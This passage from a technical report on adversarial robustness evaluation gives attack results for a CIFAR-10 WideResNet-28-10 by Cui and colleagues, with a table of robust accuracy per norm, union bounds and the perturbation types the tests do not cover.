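For ℓ0, Scionis and colleagues report a curve over the number of changed coordinates, with no score at a fixed budget. The GRS experiments tested a WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues against pixel perturbations, and the model had 2.9% robust accuracy at 20 pixels under sAA and GRS together. If those are the same weights, union accuracy with the pixel test included is at most about 3%. A report should therefore identify the exact weights file, since research groups often publish several models under one name.

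The benchmark's tables omit clean accuracy and the budget used in training, and a full report would add both. With those gaps, the report reads as follows (DOI is the benchmark's Defense Optimality Index):

| Item | Cui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|
| Norm used in training | ℓ∞ |
| Attacker | Knows the weights and succeeds with any wrong class |
| Test images | 1,000 per norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
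| Attacks | AutoAttack in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞; minimum-norm gradient attacks in all four norms, up to 12,000 queries per image and norm |
| ℓ∞, largest change to a coordinate, 8/255 | 67.8% |
| ℓ2, length of the perturbation, 0.5 | 70.1% |
| ℓ1, total change over all coordinates, 12 | 9.5%, still falling with more queries |
| Union of these three | At most 9.5%; the exact value needs results for the same images in every norm |
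| Curves, summarised by DOI | ℓ0 in coordinates 37.4%, ℓ1 27.6%, ℓ2 58.3%, ℓ∞ 83.8% |
| Not covered by these tests | ℓ0 in pixels, gradient-free ℓ0 attacks, patches, rotations, colour changes and common corruptions |
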